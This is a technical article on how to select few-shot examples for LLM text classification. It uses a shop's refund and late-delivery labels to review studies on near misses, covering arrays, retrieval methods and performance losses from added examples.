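A forced choice keeps the output simple and shows the model whether a case counts, but not why. The model might learn from the jacket example that questions never count, or that clothing never does.

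A separate label keeps information that a forced choice discards. The shop can send messages labelled "possible refund" to the refunds desk in a quiet week and ignore them in a busy one, so it can apply either of two thresholds to the same set of answers. However, the model now has to distinguish a possible refund from both a real request and an ordinary question, so the prompt needs examples close to both boundaries.

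A written rule can state the reason for a label directly. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, studied codebooks, the documents in which social scientists define their categories. They put each category into a fixed format with a definition, clarifications of what counts, "negative clarifications" of what doesn't, and positive and negative examples. In the shop's case, this might read:

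```
Label: refund request
Definition: The customer asks the shop to return money.
Clarification: Requests for part of the price count.
Negative clarification: Questions about whether a refund is
possible do not count. Neither do requests for a replacement.
Positive example: The kettle leaks. Please refund me.
Negative example: The kettle leaks. Please send me another one.
The customer wants a new kettle, so the label is "none".
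```

One of their codebooks, on political violence in Pakistan, defines a riot as a violent clash between groups, none of which is a state force. The negative example is a mob attacking police officers, with an explanation that this is a "violent political demonstration" instead because the police are a state force. The example is therefore a near miss for "riot" and a positive example for the neighbouring category.

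Halterman and Keith removed parts of the codebook step by step from the prompt for Mistral-7B to see which ones mattered. The model scored an F1 of 0.53 with the full codebook, and removing parts such as negative clarifications and examples generally lowered the score. But when only the label's name and definition were left, removing the definition raised it. The researchers warn against drawing general conclusions from one model and one codebook.

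Other tests showed that small models may ignore written exclusions. Halterman and Keith added a note to a codebook that a category doesn't apply if a document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the documents. They tested all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document, and Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B rarely got all four right. In another codebook, the category for support of welfare explicitly excludes education, yet Mistral-7B applied it to a sentence about education funding. Both models also did worse with uninformative label names, which suggests they relied on the names as well as the definitions.

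Larger models probably follow such rules better. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a reliable written note could replace many examples for GPT-6 Sol. With any model, the rule and the examples have to agree, because Mishra and colleagues found that examples can override definitions. The shop might therefore combine a forced choice with a negative clarification and use the jacket message to illustrate it. Halterman and Keith didn't test a separate label for partial cases, so it's unclear whether one would work better.

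### Showing wrong answers

A wrong-answer example could add a marked mistake to the near miss about the kettle:

```
Message: The kettle leaks. Please send me another one.
Wrong: refund request
Correct: none
```

The only addition is the mistake, so an experiment on wrong-answer examples tests whether seeing the mistake helps.

Near misses seem to help when the aim is a certain style or a stated constraint. Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, showed models a preferred and a less preferred answer to the same question. For questions from a cooking forum and from Reddit, they used the answers with the most and the fewest votes, so the less preferred answer wasn't necessarily wrong. Using answers the model had written without examples as the less preferred ones worked about as well as using unpopular human answers.

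Gao and Das also tested a task with a clear criterion for success, in which the model had to write a sentence containing five given words. Showing the model one good and one bad answer, instead of two good ones, raised the success rate by 2.9 points for GPT-3, 5.6 for ChatGPT and 2.3 for GPT-4, which reached 92.3%. Having the model first analyse how the two answers differed raised the rate further, to 94.3% for GPT-4, though part of that gain may come from the extra reasoning.

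The results for reasoning tasks conflict. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on seven datasets of arithmetic, common-sense and letter problems, with two examples per prompt. One prompt showed a correct answer to a similar question and a wrong answer to another, with a warning to avoid the mistake. On four datasets it scored lower than a prompt with two correct answers to similar questions, and on the other three it scored the same.

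Liang and colleagues proposed using the model's errors only to choose examples. For each new question, they find a similar question that the model answered wrongly, then a question similar to that one that the model answered correctly. Only the correct answer goes into the prompt. The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven datasets.

| The two examples in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
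| Correct answers to similar questions | 76.6% |
| One correct answer and one wrong answer | 75.1% |
| Correct answers to random questions | 79.5% |
| One similar question and one found through an error | 80.3% |
| Two questions found through errors | 80.8% |

The method beat similar examples by about four points, but random examples achieved most of that gain, so the errors themselves may have contributed only about one point. For the shop, the equivalent would be to collect messages the model mislabels and then show it messages of the same kind that it labels correctly.

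Errors can also become written advice. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) had a model answer a few example questions fifteen times each. The model then compared its wrong answers with the correct ones and wrote principles for avoiding the mistakes. The final prompt contained the original correct examples and these principles, but none of the wrong answers. For the shop, the model might write "A complaint about a product is not a refund request unless the customer asks for money", which is a negative clarification.

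With principles, GPT-4 improved from 72.1% to 79.6% on DROP, a set of questions about numbers in texts, but gained only 0.6 points on school mathematics. Gemini Pro fell from 28.3% to 23.7% on questions that combine several facts, apparently because its principles were too specific to the examples. Llama-2-70B did worse with principles on both mathematics tests, even when GPT-4 had written them, so a model must be able to apply principles to benefit from them.

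Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce contrastive chain-of-thought, a 2023 method that shows the model both correct and incorrect reasoning. After they improved the code that extracts the final answer from the output, the method did no better than ordinary examples and sometimes did worse.

*No Need for Explanations* (2025) found the opposite in mathematics. Models of several sizes did better when they saw wrong answers next to correct ones than when they saw additional correct examples. They also did better, on average, without explanations of the mistakes. The layout may account for some of the disagreement. In this study, the right and wrong answers were to the same question, so the model could compare them. The prompt that Liang and colleagues tested paired a right answer to one question with a wrong answer to another. It also had one fewer correct example than the prompt that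 performed better.

*The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) describes a method for models that answer questions about images. This method, too, stores the correct answer beside the wrong one for each question the model has missed. For a new question, it takes the model's first answer and retrieves past cases in which a similar answer was wrong. The prompt introduces these as tricky examples that the model previously confused with the predicted answer. With only two labels, these warnings would always favor the other label, so the shop would need to check how often they make the model change a correct answer.

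### Do models copy the mistakes they see?

A model may repeat an error that the prompt displays. If models copy labels from similar examples, as Yu and Ananiadou's analysis suggests, a wrong "refund request" next to a message about a leaking kettle could mislead them. The lower scores that Liang and colleagues report don't show whether the word "Wrong" prevents this, since a prompt can do worse without the model copying anything. A direct test would count how often the model's new errors match the displayed ones, and compare that with the count for a prompt that contains the same messages and only their correct outputs.

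Google's advice leans towards showing a model what to do. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends specific and varied examples with clear instructions, because a model might otherwise pick up unintended patterns. It doesn't discuss wrong answers. *Google Gemini Prompting Guide Analysis*, a third-party summary of Google's Gemini guide, is more explicit and lists "positive patterns over anti-patterns". It recommends asking for a haiku that ends with an assertion and showing one, rather than telling the model not to end with a question and showing a haiku that does. This advice concerns incorrect outputs, so it doesn't count against examples that correctly show the concept as absent.

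## How can examples be chosen to cover several targets at once?

A near miss marks the boundary of one target. The shop's prompt has two targets, "refund request" and "late delivery", and a real shop might have ten. The examples have to show each target present and absent. The prompt could stay short if each example covered only one target, but that works only if the model can then handle a message that contains both.

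### Do examples have to show targets together?

In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a strict version of this with invented symbols. An asterisk before two words meant "replace each word with its opposite", so "\* Dry Lie" became "Wet Stand". A hash sign after them meant "swap the words", so "Sad Less #" became "Less Sad". An input with both symbols called for both operations. The prompts mixed examples of each single operation with a few combined examples. They tested 12 open models on nine such combined tasks.

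More combined examples raised accuracy on combined inputs, but more examples of the single operations usually lowered it. For Llama-13B (2023), accuracy dropped by an average of 7.5 points when the prompt had 30 examples of each operation instead of 2. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and seeing more examples of an operation made them more likely to carry out that one alone. They seemed to match an input to any examples with similar symbols, even if those examples didn't show the whole task. Combined examples also made the models worse at single operations.

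Writing out the intermediate result in the combined examples did not stop the decline. It worked better to number the steps in every example and put question marks for the steps that a single-operation example leaves out. With 30 examples of each operation and two combined ones, average accuracy over the 12 models was 63.6% in the ordinary format, 66.7% with intermediate results and 73.4% with numbered steps. Liu and colleagues also proved that the number of examples sufficient for an idealised learner grows in proportion to the number of steps if it treats the combined task as a whole, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps if it knows which step each example shows.

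The shop's task is easier in two ways. Its model already knows roughly what a refund is, and it can look for the two topics independently, whereas the operations had to follow one another. Still, the shop could borrow the idea of marking every step by giving each target its own line:

```
Message: The kettle leaks. Please refund me.
Refund request: yes
Late delivery: no
```

Every example then shows the state of both targets, even when one is absent. In the shop's original format, the reader has to infer from "refund request" alone that nothing was late.

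Evidence from labelling tasks suggests that the original format needs examples with two topics. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 models ten examples of tasks in which a text can have several labels, such as the emotions in a tweet. As they varied the share of examples with more than one label, the share of outputs with more than one label roughly followed. If none of the shop's examples lists two topics, its model will probably seldom list two. The experiment didn't vary which labels occurred together, so it doesn't show whether a model has to see a particular pair in the examples to output it.

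The models appeared to choose labels one at a time. When they produced the first label, they often gave it nearly all the probability. On tweets, when models went on to give a second label, it differed from the one that had been second most probable in 48% to 69% of cases. The probabilities also gave little indication of whether a model was about to stop. This fits the idea that the number of labels a model gives depends partly on the format of the examples.

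A shop could avoid the problem by asking about each target in a separate prompt. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2026) tested this on relation extraction, with five relations and "no relation" as the options. Five yes/no prompts consistently gave better results than one prompt with all the options, and more than one relation got a "yes" for only 0.26% of sentences. Ma and colleagues got mixed results for emotions and moral values. Asking Llama 3 70B about each label separately raised F1 from 0.39 to 0.43 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.59 to 0.51 on another.

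Using a separate prompt for each target multiplies the number of calls, although a simple filter can reduce that number. Chakma and colleagues first checked whether the two entities in a sentence were of the right types for a relation, which eliminated 86% of the candidates. Separate prompts still need examples with different combinations of targets, because a prompt that asks only about refund requests can still lead the model to treat lateness as a sign of one.

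### How many examples does full coverage take?

Ten targets have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a short prompt. A more modest aim is to cover every pair of targets in all four states: both present, only one present, only the other present, and both absent. For three targets, four examples are enough:

| Refund request | Late delivery | Damaged item | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | absent | Do you sell this lamp in green? |
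| present | present | absent | My parcel came nine days late. I want my money back. |
| present | absent | present | The vase arrived scratched. Please refund me. |
| absent | present | present | The mirror came a week late, and it's cracked. Please send me another one. |

Any two of the first three columns contain all four combinations of present and absent. But the table also contains two accidental patterns. Every output lists either no topics or two, so a model might learn never to list just one. Damage is also present exactly when only one of the other two targets is present. A fifth example, "These curtains are the wrong colour. Please refund me" with the output "refund request", breaks both patterns.

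The number of examples grows slowly with the number of targets. Ten targets, here called A to J, form 45 pairs with four states each, and six examples cover all 180:

| Example | Targets present |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Six examples can show all four combinations of present and absent for every pair of targets. Example 1 contains none of the targets, and each target is present in a different set of three examples chosen from examples 2 to 6. Any two of these sets share at least one example, which shows both targets present. Each set also has an example that the other lacks, which shows one target without the other. With six random examples, about 62% of the pairs would lack at least one combination, even if each target had an even chance of being present in each example.

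A drawback of the design is that customers seldom raise six topics in one message. If each message contains at most two of the shop's ten targets, showing every pair together takes 45 examples. The shop would do better to cover only the pairs that customers often combine or that the model confuses. It may have to write some of these examples itself, because two unrelated topics that each appear in a tenth of messages appear together in only about one in a hundred.

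Tables of this kind come from software testing, where they are called covering arrays. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with four settings, two with three values each and two with two values each. The settings have up to 36 combinations, but nine tests cover every permitted pair of values. Tools such as ACTS and PICT generate the tables automatically.

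No published prompting study seems to have used a covering array to choose examples. *M³-Test* (2026) uses covering arrays to choose test inputs for language models that answer questions about images. It judges a set of tests by the failures they expose, because earlier work on neural networks found that higher coverage does not necessarily reveal more defects. A single test can reveal a fault that a pair of settings causes, but the examples in a prompt have to lead a model to a rule, and the four-row table shows that a wrong rule can still fit examples that cover every pair.

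### Random choice and nearest neighbours

Stratified random sampling is the simplest way to make sure every kind of case appears. The shop sorts its labelled messages into groups, draws the same number from each group at random, and shuffles the result. With several targets, each group has to be a combination of labels, one for each target. If the shop groups messages only by whether they contain a refund request, all the refund requests it draws might also mention a late delivery.

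Spreading randomly chosen examples evenly over the categories has had mixed effects. Mishra and colleagues compared ways of choosing examples for three datasets of political texts. With Llama-3.3-70B, balancing a random draw in this way raised F1 from 0.61 to 0.65 on news about protests, lowered it from 0.73 to 0.70 on reports of violence, and hardly changed it on party programmes. Zhang, Feng and Tan likewise found that covering more labels doesn't reliably help.

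Nearest-neighbour retrieval chooses different examples for each new message:

1. Turn every labelled message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Do the same for the new message.
3. Measure the similarity of each labelled message to the new one, usually by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
4. Put the most similar messages in the prompt.

In *Learn to Select* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.3% accuracy on seven tasks with eight random examples, 80.5% with examples that shared many words with the input, and 81.6% with nearest neighbours.

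Retrieval does not control how many labels the chosen examples cover. For the message "The toaster sparks. Please send me another one", the most similar examples may all come from customers with sparking toasters who wanted refunds, so every example would have the label "refund request". Liu found that when all eight examples carried one of four animal labels, the accuracy of three small models fell from between 78% and 92% to zero. Choosing the examples carefully helps only a little. In *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (2022), GPT-J, an open model from 2021, scored 52% to 53% on SST-2 with four examples of a single label, and 60% to 62% when the researchers picked examples that had worked well in other prompts.

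Those experiments, however, fixed the label regardless of the input. When retrieval returns only one label, it is often because that label is right. In the study of political texts, when all the retrieved examples agreed, their shared label was correct for 98% of violence reports, 94% of sentences from party programmes and 79% of protest reports. One-sided retrieval is riskiest for near misses such as the toaster message, which resemble their neighbours in everything except the feature that decides the label.

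Jiang and colleagues tried to improve retrieval by also matching labels. They trained a small model, RoBERTa, to estimate the probability of each label for every text. They then took the 30 nearest neighbours and ranked them by

score = 0.5 × similarity of text + 0.5 × (1 − difference in label probabilities)

where the difference, a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 to 1. Average accuracy rose from 81.6% to 84.0%. As with MarginSel, an ambiguous input tends to get examples that are ambiguous between the same labels. If the small model is confident that a message contains no refund request, though, the method will favour examples about which it is equally confident, so the prompt may become more one-sided.

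### Covering words, topics and clusters

Nearest neighbours can also repeat one another. In *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023) describe a calendar assistant adding a meeting with "Jim and his manager". The two most similar examples are both requests for a meeting with Jim, and neither shows how to find a manager. A less similar example, about Doug and his boss, shows that step.

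Their method scores the whole set of examples Z by how well it covers the aspects of the input x:

coverage(x, Z) = sum over aspects s of x of (highest c(s, z) among the examples z in Z)

Here c(s, z) measures how well example z matches aspect s. In their main version, the aspects are the input's tokens, and a token's match is its closest counterpart in the example, judged by meaning in context. The table applies the formula to the message "The kettle leaks. Please refund me", with invented scores and only three aspects:

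| Candidate example | "kettle" | "leaks" | "refund me" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My kettle leaks. Please send me another one. | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| This kettle leaks. Do you repair them? | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| The lamp is too dim. I want a refund. | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

A method that ranks examples separately picks the first two, which both have the output "none" and together cover 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 2.3. The first and third together cover 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 2.9 and show both labels.

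Checking every possible set would take too long, so the method selects examples greedily, each time adding the one that raises coverage most. Because each addition brings diminishing returns, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach a fixed fraction of the best possible coverage. When no example adds coverage, the method starts a new round. Finally, it orders the examples by their individual scores, with the best match next to the input.

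Set coverage helped most when the input combined familiar parts in a new way. Gupta and colleagues tested it on tasks that translate requests into a formal language, using Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021. Average accuracy was 53.4% with nearest neighbours and 70.3% with set coverage. On calendar requests with new combinations, accuracy rose from 11.9% to 61.2%. On ordinary classification, set coverage helped little or lowered accuracy. With a small model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, accuracy on SST-2 was 90.9% when examples were ranked separately by token matches and 61.5% when they were chosen as a set. Gupta and colleagues note that a set chosen for coverage can contain examples that have little to do with the input.

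A shop can also use the same idea to decide which messages to label. In *VERB-ICL*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) treat the entire unlabelled collection as one long input and greedily choose the messages that best cover it. A model then tries to label each chosen message, using the others as examples. When the model makes a mistake, GPT-4.1 writes a note on how to handle similar cases, and the note stays attached to that example. In a note on the jacket message, GPT-4.1 might explain that asking whether a refund is possible isn't yet requesting one.

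The researchers compared this with choosing typical messages from groups of similar ones, a method called k-means. They labelled 16 texts, and GPT-4o-mini saw eight of them for each input. The table gives average scores over three datasets for each type of task:

| Choice of texts to label | Extracting information | Translating into a formal language |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 58.8 | 25.3 |
| Coverage | 59.5 | 30.4 |
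| Coverage and notes | 60.4 | 32.7 |

The gains again came mostly in tasks that combine parts. Coverage added less than one point for extraction, which is closer to what the shop does.

Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, cover topics instead of words. Their method, TopicK, has four steps:

1. Compile a list of topics and have GPT-4o assign the main ones to each labelled example.
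2. Train a small network to predict topics from a text's embedding, so that it can also estimate the topics of new inputs.
3. Test the language model on the labelled examples without a few-shot prompt, and record its accuracy on each topic.
4. Choose the example with the highest score, discount the topics it has covered, and repeat.

The score of example d for input x is

score(x, d) = sum over topics t of (need of x for t × coverage of t by d) / accuracy of the model on t

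A topic on which the model is right half the time therefore counts twice as much as one it always gets right. The method adds ordinary similarity to this score. For Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy over six datasets was 71.3% with random examples, 77.8% with nearest neighbours, 79.3% with Gupta's set coverage and 80.2% with TopicK. Most of the improvement came from retrieving relevant examples instead of random ones, and covering topics rather than words added about one point.

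Neither method estimates how much of the task a set of examples leaves out. Xin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UCS*, do this with a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. They sort the labelled inputs into clusters according to the language model's internal representations. They then count f₁, the number of clusters that appear once in a set of examples, f₂, the number that appear twice, and so on. In its simplest form, the estimate of how many new clusters would turn up in a second sample of the same size is

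unseen clusters = f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ + …

Ten examples from ten different clusters give an estimate of 10 unseen clusters, for a total of 20 seen and unseen. Ten examples from five clusters, two from each, give an estimate of −5 unseen clusters, which the method raises to 0, for a total of 5. The researchers use a smoothed version of the formula and add a multiple of the total to the score from another selection method. The chosen examples aren't the random sample that the formula assumes, so the total is better understood as a reward for variety than as an estimate.

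Accuracy in classifying users' requests rose by up to 6.2 points when Xin and colleagues added the reward to a method that uses the same ten examples for every input. The gain was much smaller with methods that already adapt to the input, at 1.4 points in one of the better cases. On one reasoning task the gain was 12.5 points, but this was only about five answers on a 40-question test.

### Do these methods cover absence?

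A coverage score rewards examples for matching the words in a message, so it can't favour examples of a target that is absent from that message. In "Do you sell this lamp in green?", the aspects to cover are the lamp, the colour and the question. An example about green lamps scores well, but the score gives no preference to an example of a refund request. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can capture only what an input expresses explicitly.

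Topics have a similar weakness. "I don't want a refund, just send me a new lid" is about refunds, so a topic predictor would probably count it as covering that topic, just like a real refund request. TopicK could then leave out one of the two because the other already covers refunds. Clusters may make this worse because Xin and colleagues form them from the inputs without the labels, so a near miss will often fall into the same cluster as the positive example it resembles. Adding both would count as repetition, even though the shop wants to show the difference between them.

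Chakma and colleagues' hybrid method broadens the range of positive examples. They began with one example of each relation and added four or nine more from two sources. A language model wrote some, which tended to stay close to the original or mention famous people. The researchers found the others by searching 2.3 million web sentences for a similar grammatical link between two names. A sentence about a person of Scottish descent, for instance, became another example of a person's origin. Combining the sources worked better than using either alone. But the added examples are all meant to express the relation, while 95% to 97% of the test cases contained none of the target relations.

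A coverage method can account for absent targets if the aspects it covers are states of the targets, such as "refund request absent, late delivery present", rather than words or topics. The greedy procedure stays the same, and a covering array is then a set of examples that covers every aspect. The shop needs labelled messages because the states come from the labels. None of the coverage studies above tests this version.

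### Overall similarity or examples of every class?

If a shop retrieves examples for each new message, it can take the most similar ones overall or the most similar ones within each class. The second method guarantees that every label appears. Mishra and colleagues compared the two in their November 2026 study, with written definitions of the categories in every prompt. The table gives F1, weighted by how common each category is, for prompts with the same number of examples under both methods:

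| Model | Examples | Party programmes (49 categories) | Protests (5) | Violence (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| | nearest in each class | 0.513 | 0.668 | 0.719 |
| | nearest overall | 0.543 | 0.677 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | none | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| | nearest in each class | 0.527 | 0.644 | 0.767 |
| | nearest overall | 0.582 | 0.639 | 0.808 |

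Choosing examples by overall similarity worked clearly better on the two datasets with many categories and made no reliable difference on the dataset with five. Retrieving two examples for each of 49 categories fills the prompt with texts that have little to do with the input.

Much of the advantage came from the labels of the retrieved examples. The most common label made up 53% to 76% of them, depending on the dataset. Copying that label, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of Mistral's gain on party programmes and violence reports. The language model added most when the retrieved examples had mixed labels. High accuracy with retrieved examples is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to tell the categories apart.

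This concentration hurt rare categories. For party programmes, the retrieved examples included the correct category for 84% of all sentences but only 66% of those from the rarest third of categories. In the protest data, they included the category "demonstration" for only 12% of the texts that belonged to it. When every category counted equally, Llama's F1 on protests fell from 0.48 with definitions alone to 0.41 with retrieved examples.

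Every text in the study had exactly one category, so the study doesn't cover combinations of targets. Its results still suggest that the shop could reasonably choose examples from each combination. Messages with both a refund request and a late delivery are fairly rare, so choosing by overall similarity could easily miss them. With only four combinations, two examples of each make a prompt of eight, and the shop can still choose the most similar messages within each combination. The study found losses from this method with 12 and 49 categories.

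D'Oosterlinck, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning for Extreme Multi-Label Classification*, consider it generally infeasible to demonstrate every class in a task with thousands of them, and first retrieve a short list of candidates. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, likewise show the model only part of the label set for each input. Tasks with more labels also seem to need more examples. In *Seeing the Unseen*, results on a two-label task levelled off at about 16 to 32 examples, while results with many labels were still improving at 128.

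### A procedure for two targets

The shop's two targets can combine in four ways, since a message can show a refund request, a late delivery, both or neither. Before labeling any examples, the shop also has to decide how to treat partial cases. For example, it might count only actual requests for money as refund requests, and only deliveries that miss the promised date as late.

**Choose two examples for each combination.** At least one should be typical, and others should lie close to a boundary:

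| Refund request | Late delivery | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | My parcel came nine days late. I want my money back. |
| | | The tent was due in May and came in July. Please refund it. |
| present | absent | The kettle leaks. Please refund me. |
| | | These curtains are the wrong colour. Can you refund me today? |
| absent | present | My order was due last Friday and still isn't here. When will it come? |
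| | | The desk is a week overdue. Please send another one by courier. |
| absent | absent | The jacket is too small. Could I get my money back if I returned it? |
| | | Please deliver my sofa a week later than planned. |

The desk and jacket messages are borderline cases of a refund request, and the sofa message is a borderline case of a late delivery. Each target is present in half of the examples, and neither predicts the other.

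The shop should then look for accidental patterns. If the curtain message ended in "Please refund me", none of the refund requests would be a question, while two of the other four messages would be. A model could then take a question mark as a sign that a message contains no refund request.

The shop can arrange the examples in two rounds, each with one example of every combination, so that no label is concentrated at the end. The last examples shifted GPT-3's and Qwen2.5's answers in opposite directions, so no order suits every model, and it is worth testing a few that end with different combinations. If the shop retrieves new examples for every message, it can try placing the most similar ones last, as Gupta and colleagues do.

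**Measure errors separately for each combination.** An overall score can hide a large imbalance, such as the many false positives behind Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy of 66.7% in *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*. Suppose that the shop tests its prompt on 50 new messages of each kind, with these invented results:

| Messages | "refund request" reported | "late delivery" reported |
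|---|---|---|
| both targets | 44 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| refund request only | 46 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| late delivery only | 9 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| neither | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

False reports of refund requests are more common in messages about late deliveries (18%) than in messages with neither target (4%). Another clear negative like the lamp question would do little to reduce these errors. A better example to add would be a message about a late delivery in which the customer asks for something other than money.

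To predict the total number of errors, the shop has to weight these rates by how common each combination is. In the earlier batch of 1,000 messages, 120 contained only a late delivery and 680 contained neither target. The prompt would produce about 22 false reports in the first group and 27 in the second, even though the second group's rate is lower. But that lower rate is based on only two errors in 50 messages, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. The shop should test more messages from the largest group before relying on the total.

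Comparing present and absent cases after every change shows whether a new example helps the model tell them apart. Suppose the shop adds its new example and false reports among messages about late deliveries drop from 9 to 3. If the model now finds only 35 of the 50 refund requests in these messages, down from 44, d′, which measures how well the model separates the two kinds of case, is still about 2.1. The new example has made the model less likely to report a refund request when a delivery is late, but no better at recognising which of those customers want their money back.

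## When do added examples make a model worse?

Covering more combinations of targets takes more examples. Each added example makes every request longer and more expensive, and it can lower accuracy even if its label is correct. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found such losses. Some losses came from how the researchers read the models' answers, and others depended on which examples they chose.

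### Peaks and declines

In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models sort software requirements, with up to 160 examples per prompt. Functional requirements describe something the software must do, while non-functional ones describe a quality such as speed or security. The researchers built a pool of examples by taking one from each category in turn, so that rare categories were well represented. For each input, they then picked the examples that shared the most distinctive words with it.

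On the larger of two datasets, most models did best with about 5 to 20 examples. Beyond that, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B slowly got worse, while DeepSeek-V3 levelled off. Mistral-7B kept improving, and Llama-3.2-3B got worse from the start. With twelve categories instead of two, both Llama models and Gemma declined sharply. The GPT models hardly declined, and DeepSeek still improved between 120 and 160 examples.

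Tang and colleagues call the decline over-prompting, but the examples' similarity to the input changed along with their number. The most similar examples go into the prompt first, so each added one resembles the input less. A peak at ten examples could mean that the model can't handle more, or that the remaining examples were of little use for that input.

Performance peaked with fewer examples when the researchers relabelled one dataset to follow a newer industry standard. They suggest this is because the new categories match what the models learned in training. But the relabelling also reduced the number of categories from twelve to nine, and fewer categories take fewer examples to cover.

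A lower F1 score didn't always mean that a model was worse at telling functional requirements from the others. At its best setting on the two-way task, GPT-4o had an F1 of 93%, compared with 95% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o found 99% of the functional requirements but also labelled 12% of the others functional, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well it separates the two kinds) of about 3.5. Llama found 94% and mislabelled 4% of the others, for a d′ of about 3.3. GPT-4o separated the two kinds at least about as well as Llama, but it called too many requirements functional.

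Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, used far fewer examples. In July 2026 they reported how five models sorted 200 AG News articles into four topics. The table gives the F1 scores by number of examples:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
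| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Gemini and GPT-4o-mini improved slightly with added examples, but the gains could be due to chance in a test of this size. Llama 3.1 8B needed one example to do well and collapsed with eight. Llama 4 Scout did best without examples, and its performance rose and fell as more were added. Llama 3.3 70B also did best without examples, did worst with two, and partly recovered with more.

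With four topics, a prompt with one, two or three examples leaves out at least one label. This might explain part of the dip in Llama 3.3 70B, but Llama 3.1 8B did best with two examples. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that eight examples exceeded the smaller model's capacity for long prompts. That is unlikely, because the articles are short and the model can take in 128,000 tokens. The same model also did best with 10 to 20 examples in the experiments on software requirements. Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed selection of examples for each prompt length, so some of the swings in performance may come from the particular examples used.

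### Answers that a program can't read

The scores for Llama 3.3 70B were originally much lower. The program that extracted the topic from each answer failed on many of them and counted them as wrong. Dwivedi and Soni then replaced it:

| Examples | Unreadable answers at first | F1 with the first program | F1 with the corrected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
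| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

F1 seemed to drop by 0.54 when the number of examples rose from zero to five, but the drop was only 0.12 with the corrected program. Unreadable answers therefore accounted for more than three quarters of the apparent drop with five examples, and a little over a third with two.

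Even the corrected figures are uncertain, because the paper's explanation of the failures doesn't match the code it prints. The paper attributes them to long answers that end in a phrase such as "I would classify this as: World". But the first program, as printed, searches the whole answer for each label, so it would have found "World". The corrected program takes the first topic name it finds, so it would misread an answer that mentions business before choosing "World". Some of the remaining loss could therefore still come from misread answers.

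Examples can also look more helpful than they are when a scoring method misses answers in the wrong format. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems. One scoring method looked for the final number after a row of hash signs, the format used in the dataset. Qwen2.5-7B's score by this method rose from 3.0% with one example to 81.1% with sixteen. When the researchers had the model extract the final number from the same solutions, the scores were 86.9% and 84.5%, so the extra examples had taught it the format while its accuracy fell slightly.

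Before a shop compares two prompts, it should count the outputs that its software can't read. If a longer prompt makes the model write "The customer wants a refund" instead of "refund request", the shop may be able to fix the problem with a stricter output format, without removing any examples.

### The Ukrainian court decisions

In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (May 2026), Ovcharov reported one of the largest losses from added examples. He tested seven models on court decisions from Ukraine's public register. One task was to name the type of case (civil, criminal, commercial or administrative). Another was to name the outcome ("granted", "denied", "left without consideration", "partially granted" or "closed").

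A rule-based program labelled the outcomes of 300 decisions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the labels. Where the two disagreed, Nemotron Super 3, one of the models in the test, had the deciding vote. This left 273 decisions with a confirmed outcome. Of these, 230 (84.2%) were "granted", 21 "left without consideration", 15 "denied" and 7 "closed".

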